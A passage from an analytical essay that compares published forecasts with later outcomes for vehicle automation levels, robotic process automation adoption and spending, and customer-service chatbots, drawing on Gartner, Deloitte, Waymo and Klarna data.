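Duboz and colleagues, most of whom work at the European Commission's research centre, then made their own forecast. In their first baseline, level 3 reaches 1 percent of new cars in 2025, level 4 in 2035 and level 5 in 2040. In their slow and fast scenarios the dates move by five years or more, but level 3 comes before level 4 in all three. For the baseline, they reason that drivers who have good experiences with level 3 will trust the technology more and so will want levels 4 and 5.

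The researchers drew the curves with the Bass model, a standard formula for how a new product spreads. The number of new buyers each year is (*p* + *q* × *N*/*M*) × (*M* − *N*), where *M* is the number of people who will eventually buy, *N* is the number who already have, *p* is the tendency to buy without others' influence and *q* is the influence of earlier buyers. In a market of 1,000 people with *p* = 0.002 and *q* = 0.5, two people buy in the first year. Once 100 have bought, about 47 more buy in the next year. The formula gives only the shape of each curve. The researchers chose the starting years and set *q* so that the curves passed through figures from earlier forecasts. The order of the levels was therefore an assumption of the model, not a result.

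The 1 percent threshold also excludes small fleets of driverless taxis. Europeans register more than ten million new cars a year, so 1 percent is over 100,000 cars. A taxi company could serve several large cities with a few thousand driverless cars and remain far below the threshold.

These forecasts have a poor record. Duboz and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Agrawal and others, which found that by September 2022 none of the earlier predictions for levels 3 to 5 had come true. The review must have used a strict test, because by then people could buy a level 3 car in Germany and ride in a level 4 taxi in Phoenix. Carmakers missed dates too. BMW had pledged to offer level 3 in its iX electric car from November 2021, but Fortune (2021) reported that BMW dropped this plan in June 2021 over safety concerns and gave no new date.

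### What arrived, and when

Carmakers have sold level 2 cars since the early 2010s. In October 2020 Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a level 4 taxi service, with no driver in the car, to the general public in part of metropolitan Phoenix. Honda released the first level 3 cars in March 2021, when it began leasing 100 Legend sedans in Japan with a system for driving in traffic jams. Mercedes-Benz began selling its level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022 (Jones 2024, *Mercedes becomes the first automaker to sell autonomous cars in the U.S*) and brought it to the United States in late 2023.

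Level 4 taxis arrived only five months before level 3 cars, and a small delay at Waymo could have reversed the order. The gap between the two has grown much wider since then.

DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reports that Waymo had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities in September. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas at about the same time. He also cites Bloomberg's fleet estimates for each area, including more than 500 vehicles in Phoenix, where the service began, more than 1,200 in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles.

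*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone in September 2026. That is about 51,000 a day, or somewhat over 20 per car if Bloomberg's estimates are right. It also reports that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives carry no passenger, which is a weakness in the business. Waymo's growth plans may be optimistic as well. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays an interim target of 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026, which would have meant doubling the fleet in about ten weeks.

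In the West, by contrast, carmakers pulled back from level 3. In January 2026, Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that Mercedes had "temporarily scrapped" Drive Pilot, the only level 3 system for private cars in the United States. The market researcher S&P Global (2026) reported that BMW was dropping its level 3 system from the 7 Series that year, and that Stellantis had shelved its own in 2025 before selling any.

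In China, the industry ministry approved its first two level 3 models in December 2025, and a pilot fleet has driven on set routes since January 2026. According to People's Daily Online's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026), one of the two models had driven just over 150,000 kilometres by mid-October. Waymo's California rides in September alone would total ten times that distance even if each were only a kilometre long.

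### Why the taxi overtook the car

A level 3 car depends on a driver who is allowed to stop paying attention but has to be ready to take over at short notice. Good Morning America (2023) described this handover in a Mercedes. Red lights flashed, the car beeped louder and louder, the seat belt tugged, and the driver had ten seconds to respond. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 360 metres in that time, and the system has to drive safely on its own throughout. A level 3 system therefore needs much of what a level 4 system needs, at least for a few seconds, as well as a dependable driver.

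Because the manufacturer is liable while a level 3 system drives, carmakers restricted the conditions in which these systems work. S&P Global notes that early systems worked only in good weather, on approved German motorways, at up to 60 kilometres an hour. Mercedes later raised its limit in Germany to 95 kilometres an hour. Its United States version was limited to 40 miles (64 kilometres) an hour and worked only in parts of California and Nevada.

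The restrictions made the system safer but left little reason to buy it. In a test described in SlashGear's *Handing Over Control To Mercedes-Benz's Robot Chauffeur Brought Out Our Trust Issues*, Drive Pilot switched itself off every couple of minutes as traffic changed. Buyers in Germany paid €6,000 to €7,000 for the system. S&P Global concluded that the early systems work technically but are commercially unsustainable.

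A driverless taxi works only under restricted conditions, but these are much less of a problem for its operator than for a company selling cars. Car buyers expect features to work wherever they drive, while taxi passengers only need a ride within the service area. The operator can therefore choose the streets, map them in advance and add more when the cars are ready. DARPA's 1980s vehicle also worked best on a known test road, but there was no market for rides there.

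According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), the company opened its Dallas service, for example, in February to people on a waiting list, carried nearly 150,000 of them and admitted everyone in August. By then it was testing driverless cars at an airport, and it planned to test them on freeways as the last step before taking passengers there. Waymo opened its San Diego and Tampa services to everyone in October, only about six weeks after their first public riders, so the process seems to be speeding up.

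The taxi doesn't need its passenger to take over, but Stumpf notes that Waymo will have to add teleoperators, who help the cars from a distance, as the fleet grows. Teleoperators are on duty and awake, and one can serve many cars, whereas each Level 3 car relies on its own driver, who may be watching a film.

Level 4 also has a financial advantage. A level 3 car still needs a person behind the wheel, so it saves no wages. A level 4 taxi has no driver to pay and spreads the cost of its sensors over about 20 rides a day, while a private car's sensors go unused most of the time. The advantage is smaller, but remains, if the taxis drive half their miles empty.

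Some specialists predicted this. Two of the seven experts whom Duboz and colleagues interviewed in spring 2023 called level 3 a transition technology and said that level 4 could reduce demand for it. The more optimistic experts expected level 4 to start with taxis, shuttles and trucks, but only around 2030. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) had already described level 3 as "perhaps necessary, but not desirable". Level 3 has indeed proved undesirable, but Waymo's taxis have cast doubt on whether it is necessary.

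The order score barely reflects any of this. If the prediction was that levels 1 to 5 would arrive in numerical order, nine of the ten pairs are right and only levels 3 and 4 are reversed, which gives (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. But those nine pairs could hardly have been wrong, so the reversed pair was the only real test of the prediction. A system that does all the driving also has to steer and brake, so levels 1 and 2 were bound to come early, and level 5 includes every other level by definition. Levels 3 and 4 look nested too, because a level 4 system can do everything a level 3 system does under the same conditions. In practice the two were used in different conditions, and driverless travel on city streets turned out to be easier to sell than automated driving in motorway jams with a driver still in the car.

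### The case that the ladder still holds

One defense of the levels as a roadmap is that taxis and private cars are separate lines of development. Among private cars, level 2 came before level 3, and nobody sells a level 4 car yet. On this reading, carmakers have followed the predicted order so far, only more slowly than planned.

The spread of level 2 supports this. People's Daily Online reports that 70.5 percent of new passenger cars in China had it by July 2026. Level 2 systems can also do far more than they used to. In *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*, Bierenkoven describes riding through San Francisco in a Mercedes whose system follows a route from door to door. Select owners in California get the system in December 2026, and the rest of the United States gets it in spring 2027. It covers far more kinds of driving than Drive Pilot did, but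 it is level 2 because the driver has to supervise it.

Carmakers call such systems "level 2+" or "level 2++". These labels are not part of the scale, and a member of the standard's team told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), SAE's own magazine, that "There are no in-betweens!" The new labels show steady progress that the official levels miss. They also add a stage between levels 2 and 3 that the roadmaps did not forecast.

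Early in 2026 a Mercedes spokesman told WardsAuto that the company's new assistance system provided the technical foundation for higher levels. The company planned a later level 3 system for speeds up to 81 miles an hour, which would mainly need back-up steering, braking and power. Several experts whom Duboz and colleagues interviewed similarly argued that level 2 cars collect the driving data that higher levels need. S&P Global expects level 3's prospects to improve in the long run as sensors get cheaper and software gets better, but it forecasts that level 2+ will grow much faster until 2030.

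In November 2026 Mercedes's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, admitted that the company had brought level 3 to market too early. Auto24's *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США*, a Ukrainian report on the interview, says that Mercedes now plans to skip level 3 and go straight to level 4 in cars for sale, in 2030 at the earliest. Mercedes arguably did pass through level 3 on the way, but the baseline forecast expected level 3 to win drivers over, and Mercedes instead learned from it that customers wanted something else.

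The levels are more likely to predict deployment in China, because its government is steering the industry from one level to the next. Global Times (2026), in an article on Volkswagen's permit to test level 3 cars, reports that officials are working on a second batch of level 3 approvals and that mandatory safety standards for levels 3 and 4 came out in August. Volkswagen aims to have its level 3 technology ready in China by 2027. Publishing the sequence may help make it happen, as with the chip industry's roadmaps.

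In October 2026, the general manager of the Chinese carmaker Changan expected mass production of level 3 cars in 2027 and commercial operation of level 4 in 2028, according to Gasgoo's *Zhao Fei* (2026). These dates are one year apart, whereas Duboz and colleagues had placed the two stages ten years apart, so a modest delay to level 3 would be enough to reverse their order again.

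## Forecasts for robotic process automation

Vendors and consultants described robotic process automation (RPA) as a series of stages, from software that follows rules to software that makes its own decisions. They presented these stages as a path for customers to follow, whereas SAE said its driving levels implied no order of release. Gartner and the consultancy Deloitte also published figures, which makes their forecasts easier to check than most.

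### How a bot copies an invoice

Suppose a clerk has to copy invoices from a supplier's website into the company's accounting program. An RPA bot does this through the same screens the clerk uses. It logs in to the website, opens the first invoice, copies the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount into the accounting program, saves the entry and opens the next invoice. A developer can add rules, such as sending any invoice above $10,000 to a manager.

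Robotic process automation can work across two programs without connecting them directly or rewriting either one, which appeals to companies with old systems. Gartner said in November 2018 that banks, insurers, utilities and telecommunications companies were the biggest users because they typically struggled to link their accounting and personnel systems.

An RPA bot finds each field by its label, its position or an identifier in the underlying code. If an update to the accounting program renames or moves the "Amount" field, the bot may stop or paste the amount in the wrong place. A clerk would adjust without thinking, but somebody has to correct the bot's script. A company with 200 bots depends on many screens that other people can change. Fabrizio Biscotti, a Gartner analyst, said in 2020 that vendors had trouble integrating RPA across "heterogeneous, changing environments".

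### The expected sequence

In the first stage, bots follow fixed rules and need data in a fixed layout. In the second, machine learning lets them read invoices in any layout or sort emails by subject. In the third, people give the software a goal, such as settling this month's invoices, and it works out the steps itself, including writing to a supplier whose total looks wrong.

Deloitte's *The robots are ready. Are you?*, a report on a 2017 survey, called the second rung "cognitive automation". Among companies that had implemented or scaled RPA, 28 percent were already implementing cognitive automation and another 44 percent had found suitable products. In *Number of organisations scaling automation doubles in 2019* (2019), Deloitte said that 2020 looked like a "breakout year" for this rung, in which companies combine RPA with AI, but the third rung was much vaguer.

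### Gartner's spending forecast

In November 2018 Gartner forecast that customers would spend $2.4 billion on RPA software in 2022. Gartner's *Market Share Analysis* (2024) put the market at $2.6 billion in 2022 and $3.2 billion in 2023. The table compares this and other Gartner forecasts, including those from June 2019 and August 2022, with the figures Gartner later published.

| Forecast made | For the year | Forecast | Later figure | Error |
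|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | 2018 | $0.68 billion | $0.85 billion | 20% too low |
| June 2019 | 2019 | $1.3 billion | $1.41 billion | 8% too low |
| September 2020 | 2021 | $1.89 billion | $2.39 billion | 21% too low |
| November 2018 | 2022 | $2.4 billion | $2.6 billion | 8% too low |
| August 2022 | 2022 | $2.85 billion | $2.6 billion | 10% too high |
| August 2022 | 2023 | $3.35 billion | $3.2 billion | 5% too high |

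Gartner's forecast from four years ahead was closer than the one it made with five months of the year left, partly by luck, because two errors in the earlier forecast offset each other. Gartner estimated that the market was worth $680 million in 2018 and expected it to grow by about 37 percent a year, but it was worth $846 million and grew by about 32 percent a year. If Gartner had started from the correct figure and kept its growth rate, it would have forecast $3.0 billion, which is 15 percent too high.

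Gartner also publishes the spending estimates used to check its forecast, and those estimates vary. In August 2022 it put spending in 2021 at $2.39 billion, but its 2024 figures imply about $2.1 billion for that year. Part of the difference may be that one count covers customers' spending and the other vendors' revenue. With estimates this far apart, errors of 8 or 10 percent are about the smallest anyone could measure. The forecast was good, and it passes the test that Fye and colleagues used, since spending reached $2.4 billion in 2021 or 2022 on either count.

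### How many large companies used RPA

Gartner's second forecast was that 85 percent of large and very large organisations would have "some form of RPA" by the end of 2022. It estimated that 60 percent of organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue would have it by the end of 2018. In 2020 it raised the forecast for 2022 to 90 percent.

Gartner does not seem to have published a count for the end of 2022. The nearest check is *Automation with intelligence*, Deloitte's report on its 2021–22 survey, in which 74 percent of executives said their organisations were implementing RPA. The survey probably overstates use, because nearly a fifth of respondents were heads of automation, and a company that employs one has usually automated something. However, it also included smaller companies, which use RPA less than very large ones do.

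Avasant's *Robots on The Rise* (2021) and its 2023 successor, *RPA Adoption Increases as Robots Get Smarter*, report much lower adoption among organisations of all sizes, rising from 12 percent in 2019 to 26 percent in 2022 and 31 percent in 2023. The 85 percent forecast was probably somewhat too high, though it may have been about right for the very largest companies. It was also easy to meet, because an organisation with a single bot counted as an adopter.

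### The forecast for controllers

The third forecast concerned corporate controllers, who run a company's accounting. In October 2018 Gartner said that 19 percent of them used RPA and that 73 percent would by 2020. A Gartner survey reported by CFO Dive, a trade news site, also found that 19 percent used RPA, and that 75 percent wanted to use it at some point. Gartner's forecast for 2020 was therefore almost the same as the share of controllers who wanted to use RPA at any time.

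Gartner reported that 88 percent of controllers expected to have robotic process automation (RPA) by 2020. Only 29 percent of the finance departments that already had it used it for financial reporting, where controllers were reluctant to give up human judgement and feared misstatements.

No measured figure for 2020 seems to exist, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In November 2020 Alexander Bant of Gartner said that most chief financial officers had already run small experiments with RPA, AI or advanced analytics. This is a weaker claim than 73 percent of controllers using RPA, because an experiment with any of the three would count. In May 2021 Gartner described RPA as moving from testing to full adoption in most finance departments. An undated Gartner page, *Robotic Process Automation (RPA) in Finance*, says that about 80 percent of finance leaders had implemented RPA or planned to,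 which again combines users with those who only planned to use it. The forecast most likely put adoption too early, but the evidence isn't strong enough to call it a clear miss.

RPA often disappointed even the finance departments that had it. In a December 2021 Gartner survey, 400 finance leaders expected to spend more on only three of 16 automation technologies. RPA was one of the three, but they did not rate it as delivering high value. Gartner analyst Nisha Bhandare said this was because finance work is full of exceptions and depends on judgement.

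### Starting and scaling

Deloitte's surveys measured scaling as well as adoption, by recording the share of organisations with more than 50 robots or, in later years, more than 50 automations of any kind. The last column divides that share by the share that had started.

| Survey | Had started | Had more than 50 | Share of starters with more than 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 53% | 3% | 6% |
| 2018 | 67% | 4% | 6% |
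| 2019 | 58% | 8% | 14% |
| 2020 | 73% | 13% | 18% |

In 2017, Deloitte found that 53 percent of organisations had started adopting RPA and another 19 percent planned to within two years, so it projected 72 percent by 2020. The 2020 survey found 73 percent, very close to the projection, though by then Deloitte was also counting other kinds of automation. Deloitte also expected "near-universal adoption" within five years if the pace continued. By 2021–22 only 74 percent were implementing RPA, slightly fewer than the 78 percent in its 2020 survey, so adoption had levelled off well short of universal.

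Scaling went much more slowly. In 2020, after at least five years of enthusiasm, fewer than one in five organisations that had started automating had more than 50 automations, and about half were still piloting with ten or fewer. Deloitte's 2021–22 report doesn't give the share at scale, but it says the number had doubled since 2018. If that is exact, the share would be about 8 percent, lower than in 2020.

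The samples differ from year to year, so small changes mean little, and the fall in the share of starters from 2018 to 2019 probably comes from a change in the sample or question. ITPro's *Almost three-quarters of businesses now use automation technologies* gives 48 percent for 2019, ten points below Deloitte's release. Deloitte also sells automation consulting, but any resulting bias would tend to exaggerate progress, which makes the low figures for scaling more believable.

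Vendors can get a far higher figure by asking a different question. In a 2022 survey published by the RPA company Automation Anywhere, 56 percent of respondents said they were "actively scaling" automation. A company that goes from two bots to four is actively scaling, but it still has far fewer than 50. In March 2019, Gartner similarly predicted that 80 percent of organisations that had finished trials in 2018 would "aim to scale" RPA that year, a measure that counts organisations whether or not they succeed.

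### Why projects stalled

The slow scaling puzzled Deloitte because companies reported that RPA paid for itself in about a year. *The robots are waiting*, Deloitte's report on the 2018 survey, found that 32 percent of respondents named process fragmentation as the biggest barrier. In a fragmented process, people do what is officially the same task in many different ways. One office may receive invoices by email and another on paper, with an undocumented spreadsheet in between. Each variant needs its own bot or its own rules.

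Fragmentation leaves companies with many small opportunities for automation. Deloitte put the typical value of automating one task at about $50,000 and the time to introduce a bot of medium complexity at 4 to 24 weeks. If a team costs $5,000 a week, that bot costs between $20,000 and $120,000. The first few bots, which handle the busiest and most regular tasks, can pay off in months, while the thirtieth may never do so. A short payback on early projects is therefore poor evidence that a company will go on to automate at scale.

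Gartner reported in May 2021 that some organisations used only around 30 percent of their bots' capacity because of burdensome controls, such as using a separate bot for each process to prevent fraud. The number of licences and bots can therefore grow without a matching rise in work done. Most of Deloitte's respondents said that RPA had met their expectations for productivity, but over half of those in the 2021–22 survey had never calculated how much it reduced their costs.

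Research on abandoned projects is scarcer than surveys of enthusiasts. *全国自治体におけるＲＰＡの導入状況* (Imura, Ohashi and colleagues, 2020) reports a June 2019 survey of Japanese local governments, conducted for Kanagawa prefecture's policy research centre. Many reported saving a lot of time, mostly in finance and tax work, but they had also given up on RPA for many other tasks. The paper concludes that choosing suitable tasks is crucial and that introducing RPA is by no means easy. About 90 percent of respondents had RPA or were considering it, so the survey probably reveals little about governments that had no interest.

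Deloitte and Gartner count the organisations that have bots. They don't track individual bots over time, the way Gill tracked individual expert systems, so a company that retired 30 old bots and built 30 new ones would look unchanged in their figures.

### Whether AI came second

The roadmap correctly predicted the order in which vendors would sell each type of product. They sold rule-following bots first, added machine learning in the late 2010s and were selling autonomous agents by 2025. The order score is 1, but this means little with only three stages. The first two stages are also nested, since the second adds machine learning to the bots of the first.

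The order in which organisations adopted the technologies is a better test, and there the ladder did worse. In November 2018 Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications asked all 1,788 prefectures and municipalities about both, counting trials as use. Its results, in *地方自治体におけるＡＩ・ＲＰＡの実証実験・導入状況等調査について*, show AI slightly ahead of RPA:

| Local governments | Using AI | Using RPA |
|---|---|---|
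| 47 prefectures | 17 | 14 |
| 20 largest cities with special status | 12 | 8 |
| Other municipalities | About 4% | About 3% |

At least four of the cities and three of the prefectures must have been using AI without RPA, so rule-following bots cannot have been their first step towards AI. One country's local governments may not resemble companies elsewhere, but all of them replied, which surveys of companies rarely achieve.

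The predicted date for the second stage was also too early. In Deloitte's 2021–22 survey, a year or more after the predicted breakout, 46 percent of respondents planned to implement AI within three years but had not yet done so. In 2023 Avasant still called the combination of RPA and AI "the next stage", which some firms had begun to adopt.

Large language models, which AI laboratories had developed for general work with text, then spread before RPA had matured. The share of Japan's ordinary municipalities that had introduced generative AI rose from 8 to 30 percent in 2024, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2025). By October 2025, the ministry's next survey found that 1,323 of the 1,788 local governments had introduced generative AI, were testing it or planned to introduce it.

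Language models also address RPA's original weakness. With a feature called *computer use*, a model works from an image of the screen to choose where to click, so it may still work when a field is renamed. SAP, a business software company that sells RPA, lists computer use and AI agents among the forces changing the market. Arthur Villa of Gartner, quoted in Process Excellence Network's *Gartner releases Magic Quadrant for robotic process automation (RPA)*, wrote in 2025 that AI had "introduced alternatives to traditional deterministic RPA".

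RPA vendors present agents as a continuation of RPA. UiPath's *2025 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™ for Robotic Process Automation* describes a progression from simple task automation to agents that perceive, reason and act, with RPA as the tool they act through. Automation Anywhere (2025) now calls its field "Agentic Process Automation". There is some continuity. A bot that pastes an amount the same way every time is often safer for the last step of a payment than a model that chooses its action anew each time, and companies that already have bots also have the logins and approvals that an agent needs. RPA can therefore be a useful part of the third rung, but the ability to pursue a goal came from language models, and a company could buy it without ever having owned a bot.

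In 2019 Gartner expected large software companies to enter the RPA market and change it within three years. Its 2025 assessment covers 13 vendors, including Microsoft, IBM, SAP, Salesforce and ServiceNow. Only four of the 13 were among the ten biggest sellers in 2018.

So far agents have not replaced RPA. Vendors' revenue grew 18 percent in 2024, to $3.8 billion, compared with 63 percent in 2018. But as vendors build AI into the same products, it becomes harder to tell from their revenue whether customers are paying for the bots or the models.

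## Forecasts for chatbots in customer service

RPA bots mostly do copying work that customers never see. A *chatbot* is a program that answers people in written or spoken conversation, so customers notice when it fails. Forecasters expected chatbots to progress much as RPA was supposed to, from fixed rules to independent work.

The usual sequence has four stages. The chatbot first gives scripted answers to common questions, such as when a shop opens. Next it handles simple transactions, such as changing a delivery address. Later it resolves most cases from start to finish, and finally the company no longer needs most of its service staff. No forecaster seems to have published dates for all four stages, but many published a figure for one or two.

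L.E.K. Consulting described a variant in which the software starts as an assistant to human operators, learns from the data it handles, and can then "theoretically" replace them. Its example was Watson Virtual Agent, which IBM launched in 2016.

### Scripted chatbots and language models

Suppose a customer of an online shoe shop wants to return some boots. The developer of a scripted chatbot has listed the requests it can handle and written sample phrases for each, such as "how do I send this back?" The program picks the request whose samples best match the customer's message, then follows a fixed path, using only sentences written in advance. It asks for the order number, checks that the purchase is less than 30 days old and emails a return label.

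Suppose the customer writes, "One boot is a 42, the other is a 43, and I need them for a wedding on Saturday." This could be a return, an exchange or a question about delivery. The chatbot picks one of these or asks the customer to rephrase. The developer can add a path for mismatched boots, but customers will always have problems that nobody has listed, and the chatbot will fail on these much as expert systems failed on cases their rules didn't cover.

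A chatbot built on a large language model writes its reply from the conversation and from documents the shop supplies, such as its returns policy, so nobody has to anticipate a problem like the mismatched boots. If the shop also lets the model look up orders and dispatch goods, the chatbot becomes an AI agent that can send the right boot by courier. CXM's *Gartner says agentic AI will autonomously resolve 80% of routine customer service* makes the same distinction between chatbots that give scripted responses and agents that carry out the task.

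When a scripted chatbot fails, it usually displays a message that it doesn't understand. A language model may generate a reply offering a free courier that the shop doesn't provide, and the reply will look as good as a correct one. The shop therefore has to check even answers that seem fine and limit what the model may do without approval. In 2018, Gartner analyst Michael Maoz similarly recommended setting an accuracy threshold and having a person review the answers that need it.

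Forecasters working before ChatGPT came out in late 2022 had mainly scripted chatbots to go by. The misses in their forecasts for the 2020s are more striking because a technology they hadn't foreseen could have made those forecasts come true.

### Six forecasts from one firm

Gartner has published figures on automated customer service, with dates attached, for about fifteen years, and is the source of most of the later estimates in this table.

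| Made | For | Forecast | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2020 | Customers manage 85% of the relationship without a human | 48% of interactions were self-service in 2017 | Missed on the usual reading |
| January 2015 | 2017 | A third of interactions still need a person | About half did | Missed |
| February 2018 | 2020 | 25% of service operations use chatbots or virtual assistants | 37% were piloting or using them by early 2019 | Probably met |
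| 2018 | 2021 | AI completely handles 15% of interactions | 1.6% were automated in 2022 | Missed by a wide margin |
| August 2022 | 2026 | AI automates 10% of interactions and saves $80 billion in labour | About 3% in 2023, no count for 2026 | Share unknown, saving doubtful |
| March 2025 | 2029 | AI agents resolve 80% of common issues | | Not yet due |

The 2011 forecast, which appeared in a brochure for a Gartner event, is the most quoted and the hardest to interpret. The Mighty Copywriter's *In the Year 2020* (2011) reported it as a claim that corporate buyers would manage 85 percent of their supplier relationships without dealing with a salesperson. Marketing articles later repeated it as a claim that customers would not deal with a human at all. A buyer who orders online and then phones the help desk fits the first version but not the second. Neither version includes a way to measure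 85 percent of a relationship. If the figure refers to service interactions, the forecast failed, because in 2018 Maoz estimated that self-service handled 48 percent of them and expected it to handle only 64 percent by 2022.

In January 2015 Gartner said that nearly 60 percent of service interactions had needed a human agent in 2014, and forecast that this share would fall to a third by 2017. Three years later Maoz, whom Gartner had quoted in the 2015 release, expected a human to be involved in 44 percent of interactions in 2021, a larger share than Gartner had forecast for 2017.

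The adoption forecast came true. In February 2018 Gartner predicted that 25 percent of service operations would use chatbots or virtual assistants by 2020, up from less than 2 percent in 2017. By March 2019, 37 percent of the 452 service leaders in a Gartner survey were piloting or using them. In early 2022 another Gartner survey put use at 54 percent, but with only 50 respondents the true figure could have been anywhere from about 40 to 68 percent. The forecast was for chatbots used "across engagement channels", a stricter standard than having one chatbot on one web page, so it may have been closer to actual adoption than these surveys suggest.

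Maoz forecast that AI would completely handle 15 percent of interactions by 2021. He said this was an increase of 400 percent on 2017, which implies a starting point of 3 percent. In August 2022 Gartner estimated that AI automated 1.6 percent of interactions, including those it automated only in part. Automation is very unlikely to have nearly halved in five years, so the two estimates must have measured different things. Even so, the 2022 estimate was far below the 15 percent Maoz had forecast.

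The 2022 release also predicted that AI would automate one interaction in ten by 2026. A year later, Gartner estimated the share at 3 percent for 2023 and forecast 14 percent for 2027. Growth at a constant percentage rate between those figures would give 9 or 10 percent in 2026, which is consistent with the earlier forecast. Gartner does not seem to have published a count since.

The forecast saving of $80 billion looks too high even if the one-in-ten figure is right. Gartner counted about 17 million contact centre agents worldwide. If a tenth of their work costs $80 billion, all of it costs $800 billion, or about $47,000 per agent per year. The Philippine outsourcing industry had revenue of about $21,000 per worker in 2025, which had to cover wages and all other costs. The saving is plausible only if most agents work in rich countries, or if Gartner also counted time saved in conversations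 that people still handle.

### What "without a human" means

The quantity being forecast is defined differently each time, though the forecasts sound alike. Suppose 1,000 customers of a phone company have a problem on the same day. Half of them find the answer on the website or in a users' forum, and the other 500 open a chat. In 350 of the chats, a chatbot takes the customer's account number and the reason for the enquiry. It passes 100 of these chats to staff, and the other 250 end without reaching staff. In 90 of those 250, the customer gives up. The chatbot solves the other 160, all of which are among the 200 chats about common issues such as lost passwords.

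| What the forecaster counts | Forecast | Result for the phone company |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who never reached an employee | 2015 | 750 of 1,000, or 75% |
| Interactions that AI handled completely | 2018 | 250 of 1,000, or 25% |
| Chats that AI handled at least in part | 2022 | 350 of 500, or 70% |
| Common issues that AI resolved | 2025 | 160 of 200, or 80% |
| Chats in which AI solved the problem | None of the six | 160 of 500, or 32% |

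The company could truthfully announce any of these figures. Gartner's 2022 forecast used the loosest definition, because it counted even a chatbot that only collected a name and policy number. The industry also calls a conversation "contained" if it ends without an employee, even when the customer leaves in frustration.

Gartner's 2025 forecast sets a better standard because it requires AI agents to "autonomously resolve" issues. But its 80 percent figure applies only to "common" issues, which Gartner did not define. Whoever measures the result could decide which issues are common, and the easiest way to reach 80 percent would be to leave out those the software can't resolve.

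Gartner also expects customers to use AI agents of their own, for instance to cancel memberships or negotiate shipping rates. It had sketched this in 2019 in four future scenarios for self-service: "do it myself", "do it together", "let my bot do it" and "let our bots do it". Customers' agents could make the 80 percent much easier to reach without reducing the staff's workload. If a company gets 100 requests and its staff deal with 70, software resolves 30 percent. If customers' agents then send another 250 easy requests and the software resolves them all, its share rises to 280 out of 350, or 80 percent, while the staff still deal with 70.

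In the same 2025 release, Gartner predicted a 30 percent cut in operating costs by 2029. In March 2026 it predicted that by 2028 more than half of service organisations would double their technology spending without an equivalent reduction in staff. Gartner estimated in 2022 that labour can make up 95 percent of a contact centre's costs. If the other 5 percent were all technology, such a centre would have to cut labour costs by more than a third to double its technology spending and still reduce total costs by 30 percent. Both forecasts could come true only if most of the staff cuts came between 2028 and 2029 or at the other organisations.

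### How much chatbots resolve

Customers report much lower success than companies do. CX Today's *44% of Service Leaders Explored a Customer-Facing GenAI Voicebot in 2024* cites a Gartner survey of 5,728 customers. Self-service fully resolved only 14 percent of their issues, and 36 percent of the issues they called "very simple". The survey covered all kinds of self-service, most of it older than today's AI agents, so it is a baseline for the 2029 forecast but weak evidence of what the best systems can do now.

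Results also depend heavily on the type of problem. According to BizTechReports' *Only 8% of Customers Used a Chatbot During their Most Recent Customer*, which reproduces a Gartner release, chatbots resolved returns and cancellations at a very different rate from billing disputes. Yet customers were almost as likely to use a chatbot for one as for the other, which suggests they could not tell which problems chatbots handled well.

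In September 2026 Gartner reported that only 27 percent of customers would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. It advised companies to start with a few issues that the chatbot resolves reliably, and not to use it as a "containment trap" that keeps people from reaching staff. In a survey of 3,566 customers earlier that year, Gartner found that half thought generative AI made service easier, but 87 percent said that access to a human was essential. A customer who is happy to change an address with a chatbot may still want a person when a payment goes missing.

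### Klarna and the companies that rehired

The Swedish payments company Klarna is a well-known example of replacing service staff with AI. In February 2024 it announced that its chatbot, developed with OpenAI, was doing the work of 700 full-time employees. Fortune (2024) reported that the chatbot was handling two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats and that Klarna estimated the benefit at $40 million.

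In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company was recruiting people again. He admitted that it had focused too much on cost, and that the result was "lower quality". Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, describes the return to hiring as a reversal after years of presenting the company as AI-first.

The reversal was smaller than it sounds. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, the company still used a few thousand human agents, employed by outside contractors. It was testing a scheme in which people log in from home and choose when to work, as Uber drivers do, and hoped these recruits would eventually replace the contractors' staff. They were therefore not meant to take over the chatbot's work. Siemiatkowski soon clarified that Klarna was not giving up on AI, as March (2025) reports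 in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (November 2026) still listed Klarna among the companies rehiring because AI had disappointed them.

Klarna's numbers also suggest that the chatbot took the easier work. If two-thirds of the chats took the work of 700 full-time people, the remaining third should have needed about 350. Klarna still had a few thousand people a year later. Some of them probably worked part-time or handled phone calls and emails, but the chats that reached people were probably also longer and harder.

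Fortune (2026) reports that the software company Salesforce also cut 4,000 support roles. But only 20 percent of the 321 service leaders Gartner surveyed in October 2025 had reduced their staff because of AI. Most said they were serving more customers with a steady headcount. Gartner predicted that half of the companies that had blamed AI for job cuts would rehire by 2027, under different job titles. On the survey's figures, that would be about one service organisation in ten. The forecast will be hard to check, because rehiring under a different title is hard to distinguish from hiring for a new job.

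In June 2025 Gartner predicted that half of the organisations expecting to cut their service workforce significantly would abandon the plan by 2027. In September it predicted that no Fortune 500 company would have fully eliminated human customer service by 2028. The September forecast is very safe, since it would hold even if each company kept only one human agent. It is little help to a manager deciding whether to plan for 1,000 staff or 100.

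### Call centre employment

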